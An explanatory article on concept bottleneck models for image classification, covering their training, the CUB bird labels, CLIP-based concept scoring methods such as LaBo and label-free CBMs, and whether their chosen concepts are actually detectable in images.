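# Concept bottleneck models for image classification, and whether their chosen concepts can be detected

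## What a concept bottleneck model is and what it promises

A concept bottleneck model (CBM) is a classifier that first scores its input on each of a list of named concepts, such as "red belly" or "curved bill" for photographs of birds, and then computes the class from those scores alone. The scores are the bottleneck, because everything the model uses to tell one species from another has to pass through them. A person can therefore see a short list of reasons, in words, why the model chose one species over another. An ordinary image classifier's choice is harder to explain because it goes from pixels to class through millions of unnamed numbers.

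Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, gave the approach its name and its usual form. Researchers had already built classifiers for faces and animals from human-chosen attributes by 2009, but these became less popular when neural networks that learned to predict labels directly from pixels proved more accurate. Koh and colleagues found that a modern network could make its predictions through a layer of named concepts and lose little accuracy. A large literature followed. The survey *What's in the Bottle?* by Knab, Steinmann and colleagues (2026) covers more than 100 papers, 2 of them from 2020 and 50 from 2025.

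### The two steps, with an example

For an image x and a list of k concepts, a concept extractor f computes k numbers, f(x) = (ĉ₁, …, ĉₖ), where ĉⱼ is the concept score for concept j. A second function g turns the scores into a class, so the whole model computes g(f(x)). Debole, Passerini and colleagues (2025) use this notation in *If Concept Bottlenecks Are the Question, Are Foundation Models the Answer?*, while Koh and colleagues swap f and g.

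The extractor f usually has two parts. A feature extractor, which is a network with earlier training on a large collection of other images, turns the image into a vector of hundreds or thousands of numbers without names. A concept layer then turns that vector into the k concept scores. Nobody expects to read f. The readable part is g, in most models a single linear layer, which computes for every class y

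total(y) = b(y) + w(y,1)·ĉ₁ + … + w(y,k)·ĉₖ

where b(y) is a constant and w(y,j) is the weight of concept j for class y. The class with the largest total wins. The product w(y,j)·ĉⱼ is the contribution of concept j to class y, and the largest contributions make up the explanation that a CBM offers for its decision.

This example uses invented numbers for a model with three concepts and two species, A and B. The constants are zero, and each concept score runs from 0 (absent) to 1 (present).

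| Concept | Score | Weight for A | Contribution to A | Weight for B | Contribution to B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| red belly | 0.2 | 2.0 | 0.40 | −1.0 | −0.20 |
| curved bill | 0.4 | −1.0 | −0.40 | 2.0 | 0.80 |
| striped wing | 0.9 | 1.0 | 0.90 | 0.5 | 0.45 |
| Total | | | 0.90 | | 1.05 |

The model narrowly predicts B, mainly because the bill score adds 0.80 to B and takes 0.40 from A. A birdwatcher then notices that the belly in the photograph is red but in shadow, so she changes its score from 0.2 to 1.0 and leaves the other two alone. The belly now adds 2.00 to A and takes 1.00 from B, the totals become 2.50 and 0.25, and the prediction changes to A. Replacing a concept score by hand like this is called an intervention. With the other scores unchanged, any belly score above 0.25 would have changed the prediction, and a user can work that out from the weights without running the model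 again.

### Training, and the first results

Training needs images with two kinds of label: the class y, and for each concept a label cⱼ that is 1 if the concept is present and 0 if it is not. Each kind of label has its own loss, the quantity that training makes small. In the form that Debole and colleagues give,

concept loss = −(1/k) · Σⱼ [cⱼ log pⱼ + (1 − cⱼ) log(1 − pⱼ)]

label loss = −log p(y | x)

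and training averages both over the images. The number pⱼ is the concept score after a sigmoid function has squeezed it into the range from 0 to 1, so the concept loss is small when the model gives high probabilities to the concepts that the labels mark as present and low ones to the rest. The label loss is small when the model gives a high probability to the right class.

Koh and colleagues compared three ways of combining the losses. Independent training fits f to the concept labels and separately fits g to predict the class from the true concept labels, so g receives f's scores only when the model is in use. Sequential training also fits f first, but then fits g to the scores that f produces, including its mistakes. Joint training fits both at once by minimising the label loss plus λ times the concept loss. As λ approaches zero, the joint model becomes an ordinary network trained only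 to predict the class. Joint training lets the label loss change the concept scores, which allows leakage, meaning that the scores can carry information that helps predict the class but is not part of what the concepts mean.

Koh and colleagues tried all this on two tasks. The first was to name the species in bird photographs from 112 attributes. The second was to grade the severity of arthritis from 0 to 3 in 36,369 knee X-ray observations, using ten concepts, such as bone spurs and narrowing of the joint space, that radiologists had assessed for each knee. The function g was linear for the birds and a small three-layer network for the knees. Their figures below are errors on test images, so lower is better. RMSE is the root mean square error.

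| Training | Knee grade (RMSE) | Bird species (error) | Knee concepts (RMSE) | Bird attributes (error) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.435 | 24.0% | 0.529 | 3.4% |
| Sequential | 0.418 | 24.3% | 0.527 | 3.4% |
| Joint | 0.418 | 19.9% | 0.543 | 3.1% |
| Ordinary network | 0.441 | 17.5% | 0.680 (probe) | 9.3% (probe) |

The bottleneck did not hurt performance on the knee task, but it lowered species accuracy on the bird task by between two and seven points, with the smallest drop in the joint model. An ordinary network has no concept scores, so for the last row Koh and colleagues trained probes, small linear classifiers that try to predict each concept from the network's frozen internal features. The probes made nearly three times as many mistakes on the bird attributes as the CBMs did. Koh and colleagues concluded that if the relevant concepts are known in advance, it is better to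 train a network on them than to hope to find them in a finished one.

Two further results made the approach attractive. The sequential knee model needed only about a quarter of the training data to match the ordinary network. Koh and colleagues also pasted each bird species onto one kind of background for training and another for testing. The ordinary network's error rate in identifying species was 62.7%, while the CBMs' error rates were between 48% and 50%. Many species share each attribute, so it appears against many backgrounds in training, and the background predicts the attribute less well than it predicts the species. Koh and colleagues call this a toy experiment and do not expect the result to hold for an arbitrary list of concepts.

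The interventions were new. Koh and colleagues simulated an expert by overwriting the model's concept scores with the recorded labels. On the knee task, correcting two concepts reduced the error from above 0.4 to about 0.3. On the bird task, the simulated expert corrected one group of attributes at a time, such as all the wing colours, in random order. Accuracy also rose substantially, but only after several groups had been corrected. Independent training gained most from corrections on both tasks, as expected, because its g had learned from true labels, which are what an intervention supplies.

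Interventions did not always work well. In a joint knee model with a small λ, replacing the predicted concepts with the true ones made the predicted grades slightly less accurate. Using a linear g instead of a three-layer one on the knees made interventions less effective, although accuracy before intervention was similar, and Koh and colleagues could not explain why. They concluded that high task and concept accuracy is not enough to predict whether interventions will work.

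### Three claims and what they rest on

Knab and colleagues name three advantages of CBMs over opaque networks. Users can see which concept scores and weights produced a decision. They can also correct a decision, as the birdwatcher did. And developers can find faults more easily, since a wrong answer comes either from a wrong concept score or from wrong weights on correct scores. If a model calls a living room a bedroom, a developer can check whether it gave "bed" a high score with no bed in the picture, or scored the concepts correctly but weighted them badly.

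All of this depends on each score measuring the concept it is named after. Suppose the "red belly" score in the worked example actually tracks warm evening light. The arithmetic in the table stays the same, and a user still reads that the belly counted against A, when it was really the light. The developer is misled too, because a score that happens to be right for the wrong reason passes her check and fails later on photographs taken at noon.

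The harm to corrections is less obvious. *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB* (Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues, 2026) points out that g learns what a score means from the model's own scores. If the "curved beak" score really responds to cues to the species as a whole, g learns to treat it as evidence of species. When a person looks at the beak and enters a correction, her number means something different from the scores g learned from, so its effect on the answer no longer reflects her judgment about the beak. This argument applies to sequential and joint training. In independent training, g learns from the concept labels instead, so a correction keeps its meaning as long as the labels had the right meaning.

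Koh and colleagues acknowledged that the validity of interventions depends on how well the predicted concepts match the true ones. They estimated that match by concept accuracy on held-out images, but cautioned that a model can score well through spurious correlations if the held-out images share them. Within a year, *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (2021) used post hoc interpretability methods, which trace a score back to the parts of the image that influenced it, and concluded that the learned concepts did not correspond to anything semantically meaningful in the input. Saralajew and colleagues describe its bird examples as heat maps in which the scores for wing pattern or leg colour drew on the whole bird. A handful of heat maps is weak evidence for such a general conclusion, but it was enough to show that a model with 97% concept accuracy can still score a concept on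 the wrong basis.

### The bird dataset and its labels

The way the labels were collected helps explain how that can happen. The bird photographs come from the Caltech-UCSD Birds dataset, or CUB, the standard test for CBMs. Wah, Branson and colleagues, in *The Caltech-UCSD Birds-200-2011 Dataset*, collected 11,788 photographs of 200 species from the image site Flickr, about 60 for most species. They took 312 yes-or-no attributes from an online tool for identifying birds. The attributes fall into 28 groups, such as belly colour, which has 15 options. Workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks, marked the attributes for every image. Wah and colleagues warned that such labels contain more error and personal judgment than species names.

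Only one worker labelled the attributes of each image, and the workers were not bird experts. Koh and colleagues found, for example, that some workers marked a red belly and others a rufous (reddish-brown) one for the same species. To remove this noise, they took a majority vote within each species. If more than half of the crow photographs had the label "black wings", every crow photograph got that label. They then kept the attributes that at least 10 species had after the vote, which left 112 of the 312. Most later work uses this version. Koh and colleagues called the shared labels an approximation that is mostly true of CUB, with exceptions where something hides part of the bird or where males, females and young look different.

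The vote has a side effect that is easy to overlook. All photographs of a species now carry the same 112 labels, and each species has its own pattern, so the labels amount to a barcode for the species. Saralajew and colleagues note that a model could recognise the species by any means whatever, look up its row in a table and reach 100% concept accuracy without examining a single belly. The labels also describe things that nobody can see. A photograph of a bird whose legs are behind a branch still carries the leg colour of its species. (Koh and colleagues allowed for this in their interventions, where they used the dataset's visibility marks and set hidden attributes to zero, but not in training.)

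Saralajew and colleagues found that the species-level labels agree with the original per-image labels on about 82% of image-attribute pairs, and on about 84% of those where the worker was fully certain. They infer that a model relying only on the evidence in each photograph would agree with the species-level labels about 82% of the time, and that anything far above this, such as the 97% in Koh and colleagues' results, must come from recognising the species. This inference is a little too strong, because some of the disagreement comes from workers' mistakes, including mistakes by workers who were certain, and a careful observer would side with the majority in many of those cases. The ceiling for such a model is therefore probably higher than 82%, but hidden parts and differences within species keep it below 100%.

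In a related test, Saralajew and colleagues had classifiers predict the species from the per-image attribute labels alone. The best reached 37.5% accuracy, while the accuracy reported for CBMs on CUB is commonly 70% or more. Either the concept scores of those CBMs carry more information about the species than the attributes do, or an image model detects degrees of evidence that a yes-or-no label doesn't record. Saralajew and colleagues allow for both explanations and treat the 37.5% as a reference point rather than an upper limit.

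Label quality affects accuracy as well as meaning. *An Analysis of Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) reports that deliberately adding 10% noise to the training labels on CUB cut accuracy by 16.6%, and 30% noise cut it by 51%. Corrupting the concept labels alone did almost as much damage as corrupting both concept and class labels. On AwA2, a dataset of animal photographs, 30% noise cut accuracy by only 9.4%, so CUB seems unusually sensitive to label noise.

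### CLIP, and three meanings of "detectable"

Few image collections have attribute labels even as good as CUB's, and many recent CBMs do without them by taking their concept scores from CLIP, OpenAI's image-text model. CLIP has an image encoder, which turns a picture into a vector, and a text encoder, which turns a piece of text into a vector of the same length. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trained the two together on 400 million images and their accompanying texts from the internet. The training is contrastive, meaning that for each batch of N images and their N texts, the encoders learn to make the vectors of the N true pairs similar and those of the N² − N false pairs dissimilar. Similarity is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors, which equals their dot product after each is scaled to length 1.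 This cosine similarity between an image's vector and a text's vector is called the CLIP score. To classify a picture without any labelled examples, one writes a short text for each class ("A photo of a" followed by the name works well) and picks the class with the highest CLIP score. The text vectors serve as the weights of a linear classifier, so the classifier needs no training of its own.

The same method gives a score for "curved bill" or any other phrase, but the score may not depend on whether the image shows a curved bill. People usually write the list of concepts before checking what the feature extractor encodes. A concept chosen this way is a specified concept. Calling it "detectable" can mean three different things, and evidence for one is often not evidence for another.

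A concept is *visible* if people can see it in images and it occurs in the data. A bird's song is not visible because people can't see it in an image. Debole and colleagues found that popular CLIP-based CBMs included non-visual concepts, and that these still affected the models' decisions. A concept can also be too rare in the data. Radiologists can see a bone cyst in a knee X-ray, but the cyst concepts were absent from at least 95% of the training images. Koh and colleagues dropped 8 of the 18 concepts, including cysts and other rare findings, because they had too few positive examples to learn from and keeping them made the grading worse.

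A concept is *encoded* if a detector trained on labelled examples can read it from the features. The number of objects in a scene is plainly visible, yet CLIP's features encode it poorly. Radford and colleagues trained a linear probe on the features of a large version of CLIP to count the objects in computer-generated scenes. With eight possible answers, the probe was right 57.8% of the time. This is well above chance, so the features contain some information about number, but not enough for a CBM to rely on the concept "five objects". A failed probe is weaker evidence than a successful one, because a more flexible detector trained on more than this probe's 2,000 images might have done better.

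And it is *reachable from text* if its written name, passed through the text encoder, gives a working detector without any labels. Satellite photographs show how far this can lag behind. On EuroSAT, a set of such photographs in ten classes, a trained probe on the same version of CLIP named the class correctly in 98.2% of cases, while the classifier made from the class names managed 59.9%. The features separate the classes almost perfectly, but the names do not point to the right place in them. On the counting task the names reached 24.3%, less than half of the probe's already poor result. Across most of the 27 datasets that Radford and colleagues tested, the classifiers made from names were 10 to 25 points behind the trained ones. (The probes read the features just before CLIP's last linear step and the names work just after it, so the comparison is not perfectly like for like.)

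Ambiguity explains some of the gap. "Boxer" is a dog breed in one of the datasets, but a text encoder given only the word can't distinguish the dog from the athlete. ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, has one class for the crane that is a bird and another for the crane that is a machine. Radford and colleagues found that better wording raised accuracy on ImageNet by almost five points. The two kinds of accuracy also have a correlation of 0.82 across datasets, so classifying images from text tends to work better where CLIP's features are already good. But these results are for whole classes, such as breeds and types of land. They may not hold for an attribute like "curved bill", which is part of an object and is seldom mentioned in captions on the internet.

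The labels in CUB make it hard to test whether a concept is encoded, even in the plain sense of the word. A probe trained to detect "yellow legs" from species-level labels can do very well on photographs that show no legs, because the features of CLIP or any other good network identify the species, and the species determines the label. High probe accuracy therefore shows only that the features encode the species. Testing whether they also encode leg color requires labels that differ between photographs of the same species, or photographs edited to change only the legs.

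## How CLIP-based models score concepts without concept labels

Labelling concepts by hand takes one judgment per concept per image. The bird dataset CUB required about 3.7 million judgments. ImageNet has more than a million training images, so labelling them for the 4,505 concepts of one early ImageNet CBM would have taken more than 4.5 billion. A hand-labelled list is also hard to extend if it lacks a concept the task needs.

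From 2022, several groups replaced concept labels with CLIP scores. A new phrase needs no labelled examples, so the concept list can be any length. The approach spread quickly. Sammani, Fischer and Deligiannis (2025), in *CLIP-Free, Label Free, Unsupervised Concept Bottleneck Models*, describe reliance on CLIP as a general feature of modern CBMs, and recent work such as *Hierarchical, Interpretable, Label-Free Concept Bottleneck Model* (2026) still extends designs from 2022 and 2023. Those designs differ in the source of the concept list and in how they score each phrase. They all depend at some point on a concept being detectable, but they usually don't check this against the images.

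### Post-hoc CBM: concepts as directions

Yuksekgonul, Wang and Zou (2022), in *Post-hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, took a finished network, left it unchanged and added the concept layer afterwards. If z is the feature vector of an image, each concept j gets a vector vⱼ of the same length, its direction, and the concept score is

ĉⱼ = (z · vⱼ) / ‖vⱼ‖²

which measures how far z extends along that direction. A sparse linear layer (one whose training pushes most weights to zero) then computes the class from the scores.

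A direction can come from example images. Yuksekgonul and colleagues collected 50 images with the concept and 50 without it, fitted a flat boundary between the two groups of feature vectors, and used the vector at right angles to the boundary as vⱼ. The examples may come from another dataset. For a skin lesion classifier, the team learned eight concepts, such as irregular streaks, from a separate dermatology collection. This method still needs some labels, but far fewer than an original CBM, which needed 20 times as many concept annotations to perform similarly on CUB.

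If the feature extractor is CLIP's image encoder, a concept's direction can also come from text, without any examples. The text encoder turns the word "stripes" into the vector for that concept. When the image and text vectors both have length 1, the concept score is the CLIP score. Yuksekgonul and colleagues took their phrases from ConceptNet, a public database of everyday facts. For each class, they looked up its properties and what it has, is, is part of, and is made of.

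The table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, two sets of tiny photographs in 10 and 100 classes respectively, and mean average precision on COCO-Stuff, a set of photographs of everyday scenes. All figures are percentages.

| Model | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | COCO-Stuff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original network | 88.8 | 70.1 | 77.0 |
| Directions from example images | 77.7 | 52.0 | 74.1 |
| Directions from text | 83.3 | 60.0 | 75.5 |
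| Directions from text, plus residual | 87.4 | 69.1 | 76.9 |

Text did better than example images on all three, but this doesn't show that text detects concepts better. The text lists had 206, 527 and 822 concepts, against 170 for the example images, and a longer list gives the final layer more inputs.

The last row shows the effect of the residual term. After fitting the concept weights, Yuksekgonul and colleagues fixed them and trained a second linear function r, which takes the whole feature vector and adds to each class total:

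total(y) = b(y) + Σⱼ w(y,j)·ĉⱼ + r(y, z)

The residual recovers nearly all of the lost accuracy, but it bypasses the bottleneck, so the named concepts no longer account for the whole decision. Yuksekgonul and colleagues report that it changes the prediction only when the concept part is wrong. This limits the problem, but the named concepts still fail to explain the predictions that the residual changed. The residual also makes edits to the model less effective. In ten tests where a class had a misleading companion in training, such as tables always photographed with a dog, deleting the companion concept's weight and rescaling the others raised accuracy by 9.3 points without the residual and by 5.8 with it, presumably because some information about the companion remained in the residual.

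Using either kind of direction assumes that the concept can be detected from the image features. With 100 example images and feature vectors of several hundred numbers, a flat boundary can separate the examples under almost any division into two groups, even a random one. Fitting a boundary therefore produces a direction whether or not the features encode the concept, and only a test on further labelled images can distinguish the two cases. A text direction also requires CLIP to link the concept's name to the matching image features. Yuksekgonul and colleagues found that CLIP was good at concepts in natural photographs, such as "red" or "thorns", but less reliable for specialised ones such as "blue whitish veils", a sign of melanoma.

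For common objects, there is evidence that a concept's score is related to the thing it names. Thirty machine-learning practitioners saw the ten concepts with the largest weights for a class and deleted those that made no sense, such as "cat" for keyboards. In that task, all the training photographs of keyboards contained cats, and none of the test photographs did. Across nine such tasks, using concept directions derived from text, the deletions raised accuracy on the affected class from 62.0% to 71.9%, while deleting the same number of concepts at random lowered it to 60.4%. Choosing by name should not have beaten choosing at random if the "cat" score had nothing to do with cats. The result may not carry over to bill shapes or skin textures, because a cat is a whole object and they are not.

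### LaBo: thousands of phrases from a language model

ConceptNet covers ordinary words but yields nothing useful for specialised class names such as "Groove-billed Ani", so a model built from its entries for CUB reached only 2.19% accuracy. *Language in a Bottle* (Yang, Panagopoulou and colleagues, 2022) uses the language model GPT-3 instead. Its method, LaBo, prompts GPT-3 with requests such as "describe what the axolotl looks like" and collects 500 sentences per class. A second language model cuts the sentences into short phrases, and a text search deletes the class name wherever it occurs.

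From the candidates S(y) for class y, LaBo then selects a set C(y), by default 50 phrases, which makes 10,000 for the 200 species in CUB. It looks for the set that maximises

F = α · Σ D(c) + β · Σ maxφ(c₁, c₂)

The first sum adds up D(c) over the selected phrases, and D(c) is higher for phrases that separate the classes. To compute it, LaBo averages the CLIP scores of phrase c with the training images of each class, then divides each average by the total over classes to get shares p(y|c) that add up to 1. Then D(c) = Σ p(y|c) · log p(y|c), summed over classes, which is highest when a few classes hold most of the total. The second sum adds up the text similarity φ between each candidate c₁ and the closest selected phrase c₂, so it is high when the selection covers the range of candidates. LaBo adds phrases one at a time, each time choosing the one that raises F most.

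The concept score is the CLIP score, so it needs no training. LaBo learns only the class weights, which start higher for phrases that GPT-3 wrote about that class. It then applies a softmax to them, a function that makes numbers positive and scales them to add up to 1. (Yang and colleagues say the weights are scaled across concepts, but their printed formula sums over classes.) Either way, every weight is positive, so no concept in a LaBo explanation can count against a class the way the curved bill counted against species A in the earlier worked example.

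LaBo averaged 63.4% accuracy across 11 datasets with a single training image per class, against 51.7% for a linear classifier on CLIP's features. With all the training images, it fell slightly behind, at 85.7% against 87.4%. Careful selection of phrases then made little difference, since phrases drawn at random from each class's candidates reached 85.1%.

F does not measure whether people can see a concept. D(c) is high for any phrase whose CLIP scores differ between classes, whatever causes the difference. The phrase might describe a visible feature of one species, or it might just be close in meaning to the species' name. Yang and colleagues print the three phrases with the largest weights for some classes. Those for the tiger lily include "scientific name is lilium columbianum", because the text search had removed the common name but not the Latin one.

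Yang and colleagues also paid workers to look at the ten images with the highest CLIP scores for each of the most heavily weighted phrases and mark those that the phrase described. On average over the 11 datasets, the workers marked 14.1% of the images, compared with 22.5% for randomly selected phrases. Yang and colleagues suggest that LaBo's selection method favours more specific phrases, which are harder for CLIP to match to images, and add that CIFAR's low resolution lowered the ratings. On ImageNet alone, LaBo's phrases did better than phrases from Wikipedia or a dictionary. Even so, 14.1% is a poor result, given that the workers saw only the images with the highest CLIP scores for each phrase.

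### Label-free CBM: a new layer that copies CLIP

A model that uses CLIP scores directly has to use CLIP's image encoder. *Label-Free Concept Bottleneck Models* (Oikarinen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) instead trains a concept layer on the features of any other network to approximate CLIP's scores, so CLIP is needed only during training. The paper used a standard ImageNet-trained network for ImageNet, and for CUB a network already trained to tell the 200 bird species apart.

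The list again comes from GPT-3. For each class, Oikarinen and colleagues asked it to list the features most important for recognising the class, things commonly seen around it, and broader categories that contain it. For CUB, they used only the request for features. They ran each request twice and pooled the answers. After some filtering, they computed a CLIP score for every training image paired with every remaining phrase.

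The new concept layer is a matrix W that turns a feature vector z into concept scores, ĉ = Wz. For one concept, let pᵢ be the CLIP score of training image i and qᵢ the score from the new layer. Training first standardises both lists, so that each has mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and then maximises their "cosine-cubed" similarity:

sim(p, q) = Σᵢ pᵢ³qᵢ³ / ( √(Σᵢ pᵢ⁶) · √(Σᵢ qᵢ⁶) )

This is the cosine similarity between the two lists after cubing every entry. The loss is the negative of this similarity, summed over all concepts. Cubing gives extreme images much more influence. An image three standard deviations above the mean in both lists adds 27 × 27 = 729 to the numerator, while an image one standard deviation above adds 1. Without cubing, they would add 9 and 1. Oikarinen and colleagues tested the measure by naming the output units of an ImageNet classifier, whose true roles are known.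 They named 63% of the units correctly on average with cosine-cubed, and 10% with the plain cosine.

The final layer is linear and sparse, with 25 to 35 non-zero weights per class. For a photograph of a red-headed woodpecker, the main reason for the prediction is "a red head", and the absence of "a rosy breast" also supports it. Accuracy was 74.3% on CUB and 72.0% on ImageNet, compared with 76.7% and 76.1% for the original networks.

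Oikarinen and colleagues passed every list through five filters. The table shows each filter's rule and what it removed from a list of 177 phrases for CIFAR-10.

| Filter | A phrase goes if ... | Removed for CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Length | it has more than 30 characters | 3 phrases |
| Class names | its text similarity to a class name is above 0.85 | 10, including "a cat" and "vehicle" |
| Duplicates | its text similarity to another phrase is above 0.9 | 10, including "4 wheels" (close to "four wheels") |
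| CLIP score | its five highest CLIP scores in the training images average below a cut-off | "a bit", "a mechanic", "legs", "long legs", "passengers", "several seats inside", "windows all around" |
| Reproduction | the new layer's similarity to CLIP's scores is below 0.45 on validation images | "a bed", "a coffee mug", "a crew", "a house", "a wheel" |

Oikarinen and colleagues chose the CLIP cut-offs mainly by trial and error. They used 0.25 for both CIFAR datasets, 0.26 for CUB, and 0.28 for ImageNet and the scene dataset Places365.

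### What the filters test

The filters help somewhat. Without them, the three largest weights for "automobile" were on "cars", "car" and "a car", and "a bed" also had a small positive weight. But only the last two filters relate to whether a concept can be detected, and both compare a phrase with CLIP's scores rather than with a person's judgment of an image.

The stated purpose of the CLIP cut-off is to remove concepts that do not occur in the training data. But the filter removed "legs" for CIFAR-10, even though the dataset contains thousands of photographs of horses, deer and dogs. The reproduction filter removed "a wheel", even though there are also thousands of photographs of cars and trucks. "Four wheels" and "a steering wheel" stayed and received the largest weights for "automobile". A steering wheel is hard to make out in a 32-by-32-pixel photograph of a car, but it is closely connected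 with cars in the texts CLIP learned from, and that may well be enough for a high score.

The cut-off also depends on the size of the dataset. The average of the five highest scores tends to rise with the number of images, because more images give more chances of an unusually high score. Oikarinen and colleagues noticed higher values on larger datasets and raised the cut-off accordingly.

The reproduction filter compares the new layer's scores with CLIP's. Suppose again that the score for "red belly" follows warm evening light rather than belly colour, and that this time the score is CLIP's. If the feature extractor encodes the light, the new layer can copy the score almost perfectly, including the mistake, and the concept passes. On CUB the features come from a network trained to recognise species, so the layer can also copy any part of a CLIP score that depends on the species as a whole.

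The cut-off of 0.45 is also lenient. It is the cosine of a 63-degree angle, where 0 degrees means perfect agreement and 90 degrees means none. Even if CLIP's own scores had a similarity of 0.9 to the correct labels (an angle of 26 degrees), a concept that just passed the filter could have a similarity to those labels anywhere between 0.02 and 0.79, because the two angles may add up or partly cancel. Most concepts probably pass by a wider margin, but the filter doesn't guarantee it.

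Neither filter guarantees that the concept scores for a particular image are correct, which matters because users read explanations one image at a time. Oikarinen and colleagues show a photograph of a kitchen strainer that their ImageNet model misclassified as a poke bonnet, a kind of hat, because the score for "a hat" was 2.70. When they set that score to zero by hand, the model classified the image correctly. They list wrong concept scores as one of four types of error in the model, and say that these are hard to fix because everything before the concept scores remains a black box.

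High classification accuracy doesn't show that a model can detect its concepts either, because the models classify about equally well with or without the concepts that the filters reject. On CIFAR-10, the model was 86.3% accurate with all five filters and 86.6% with none. On ImageNet, dropping either the CLIP filter or the reproduction filter changed accuracy by less than 0.1 points. Accuracy also stayed within 0.1 points when Oikarinen and colleagues had GPT-3 write a new ImageNet concept list, although the concepts and weights that explained a given image could be quite different.

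Better evidence comes from a study in which paid workers saw the ten highest-scoring images for each of the 4,505 ImageNet concepts. In 76.4% of ratings, they agreed that the concept's name described the images. Oikarinen and colleagues also named the internal units of an ordinary network by matching them with CLIP, and workers agreed with those names in 65.2% of ratings, so the concept layer improved on ordinary units. But ten top-scoring images cannot show how often a score misses a concept that is present. And if the ten images for "a red head" are all red-headed woodpeckers, workers will agree with the name even if the score detects the species rather than the red head.

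Oikarinen and colleagues say the method works best where CLIP works well. For specialised fields such as medicine, they recommend methods that use concept labels when labels exist.

### Listed concepts that no photograph can show

A text encoder turns any string into a vector, so every phrase gets a score for every image, including phrases about sound, taste or history. In *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations*, De Santis, Tong and colleagues (2026) give "spicy" and "loud" as examples of non-visual concepts in concept lists. They also point out that a concept chosen in advance may be impossible to learn from the available data.

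Phrases that describe nothing visible sometimes get large weights. Yang and colleagues print the three most heavily weighted phrases for each class, and these include "generally not painful" for dermatofibroma (a benign skin growth) and "breeds in greenland, iceland, and northern russia" for the Arctic tern. For archery, they include advice on keeping bows and arrows in a safe, dry place. One non-visual phrase for the Barberton daisy is also false, because it gives the flower the dandelion's scientific name. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that GPT-3's knowledge of flowers is largely non-visual.

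Debole and colleagues found phrases about song in published concept lists for CUB, a dataset of bird images. The label-free list includes "loud, rasping voice" and "a loud, high-pitched song", and LaBo's includes "song is a trill". The label-free list also has concepts unrelated to birds, such as "a Mohs hardness of 10", which is the hardness of diamond. These lists had already been through at least some filtering. Debole and colleagues count 370 concepts in the label-free list, while the finished model of Oikarinen and colleagues has 211, so a later filter may have removed some of these phrases.

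CLIP scores might not screen out a bird's song as a concept, because captions that mention a loud song tend to accompany pictures of songbirds. The phrase can therefore have a fairly high CLIP score with those pictures and a lower one with pictures of ducks, which may help the model separate species. But the explanation "because of its loud, high-pitched song" is false, because the model can't have found a sound in a photograph.

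A person could delete phrases that don't describe anything visible by hand, which would take about an hour for a list of 200 but longer for LaBo's 10,000. *AnyBottle* (2026) criticises label-free CBMs for using lists larger than any task or single prediction needs, and selects a small set of concepts from the features. *Concepts from Representations* (2026) also starts from the features and names the concepts afterwards. Checking for visibility by hand is still worthwhile, but it doesn't show whether the features encode a visible concept or whether scoring images against the concept's name detects it.

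### Switching concepts on and off for each image

Panousis, Ienco and Marcos (2023), in *Sparse Linear Concept Discovery Models*, tried to make the model itself decide which concepts are present. Their concept discovery model (CDM) uses the label-free lists and raw CLIP scores, but multiplies each score by a switch sⱼ that is 1 or 0:

total(y) = Σⱼ w(y,j) · sⱼ · ĉⱼ

A second linear function of the image's feature vector gives the probability that each switch is on. Training penalises the model for departing from a starting probability of 0.0001, so a switch tends to stay off unless turning it on helps classification. With the larger of the two CLIP versions that Panousis and colleagues tried, the model reached 79.5% accuracy on CUB, compared with 75.1% without switches, and turned on an average of about 28 of the 211 concepts per image. On ImageNet it reached 79.3%, compared with 77.9% without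 switches, and turned on an average of about 314 of 4,505 concepts.

Training uses only class labels, so a switch learns to turn on when its concept helps to predict the class. This doesn't necessarily mean that the concept is in the image, although Panousis and colleagues call an active switch a sign that it is. The switches are also computed from the complete feature vector, so their pattern can give the final layer information about the class that the CLIP scores don't contain. This may explain some of the gain in accuracy.

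According to Panousis and colleagues, the model can switch off an unrelated concept that CLIP scores highly, but it can't recover a concept that is in the image if CLIP gives it a score of zero, because a switch can only multiply the score by 1 or 0. In practice, CLIP scores rarely reach zero. The more common problem is that a concept in the image scores barely higher than it would if it were absent.

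### Small differences, and what standardising does to them

Oikarinen and colleagues kept a phrase if its cosine similarity to the five best-matching images in the whole dataset averaged above a cut-off of 0.25 to 0.28, where the maximum possible is 1. Most other images score lower, and a phrase's scores across a set of similar photographs lie close together. The difference in score between a photograph that shows the concept and a similar one that doesn't must therefore be small, perhaps 0.01.

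Here is an example with invented scores for six photographs of birds. The first three birds have a curved bill and the last three do not. None of the photographs contains information about the birds' songs.

| Photograph | "curved bill", raw | "curved bill", standardised | "loud song", raw | "loud song", standardised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (curved) | 0.282 | 1.48 | 0.271 | 0.77 |
| 2 (curved) | 0.276 | 0.74 | 0.269 | −0.77 |
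| 3 (curved) | 0.267 | −0.37 | 0.270 | 0.00 |
| 4 (straight) | 0.273 | 0.37 | 0.272 | 1.55 |
| 5 (straight) | 0.265 | −0.62 | 0.268 | −1.55 |
| 6 (straight) | 0.257 | −1.61 | 0.270 | 0.00 |

Both phrases average 0.270 and would pass the CLIP cut-off for CUB. A curved bill raises the score by 0.010 on average, from 0.265 to 0.275. Within each group, scores also vary by about 0.006 for other reasons, such as pose, lighting or how much of the frame the bird fills, so the curved bill in photograph 3 scores below the straight one in photograph 4, and no threshold classifies all six photographs correctly.

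Standardising a column means subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation, which is 0.0081 for "curved bill". This makes every difference between scores about 124 times larger. The gap between curved and straight bills grows from 0.010 to 1.24, and the variation within each group grows from 0.006 to about 0.8. The numbers are easier to read, but the ratio of the gap to the variation stays the same, and photograph 3 still ranks below photograph 4.

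For "loud song" the standard deviation is only 0.0013, so standardising multiplies the differences by about 775. Variation in the third decimal place, which doesn't reflect any actual song, becomes as large as the variation for "curved bill". To change a class total by 1 using the raw difference of 0.002 between photograph 4 and the average, the final layer would need a weight of 500, which a penalty on large weights discourages. After standardising, it needs a weight of only about 0.65. The penalty therefore no longer discourages the layer from using a concept whose score hardly changes with the image. If the tiny differences happen to correlate with species in the training data, "loud song" can become one of the reasons for a decision.

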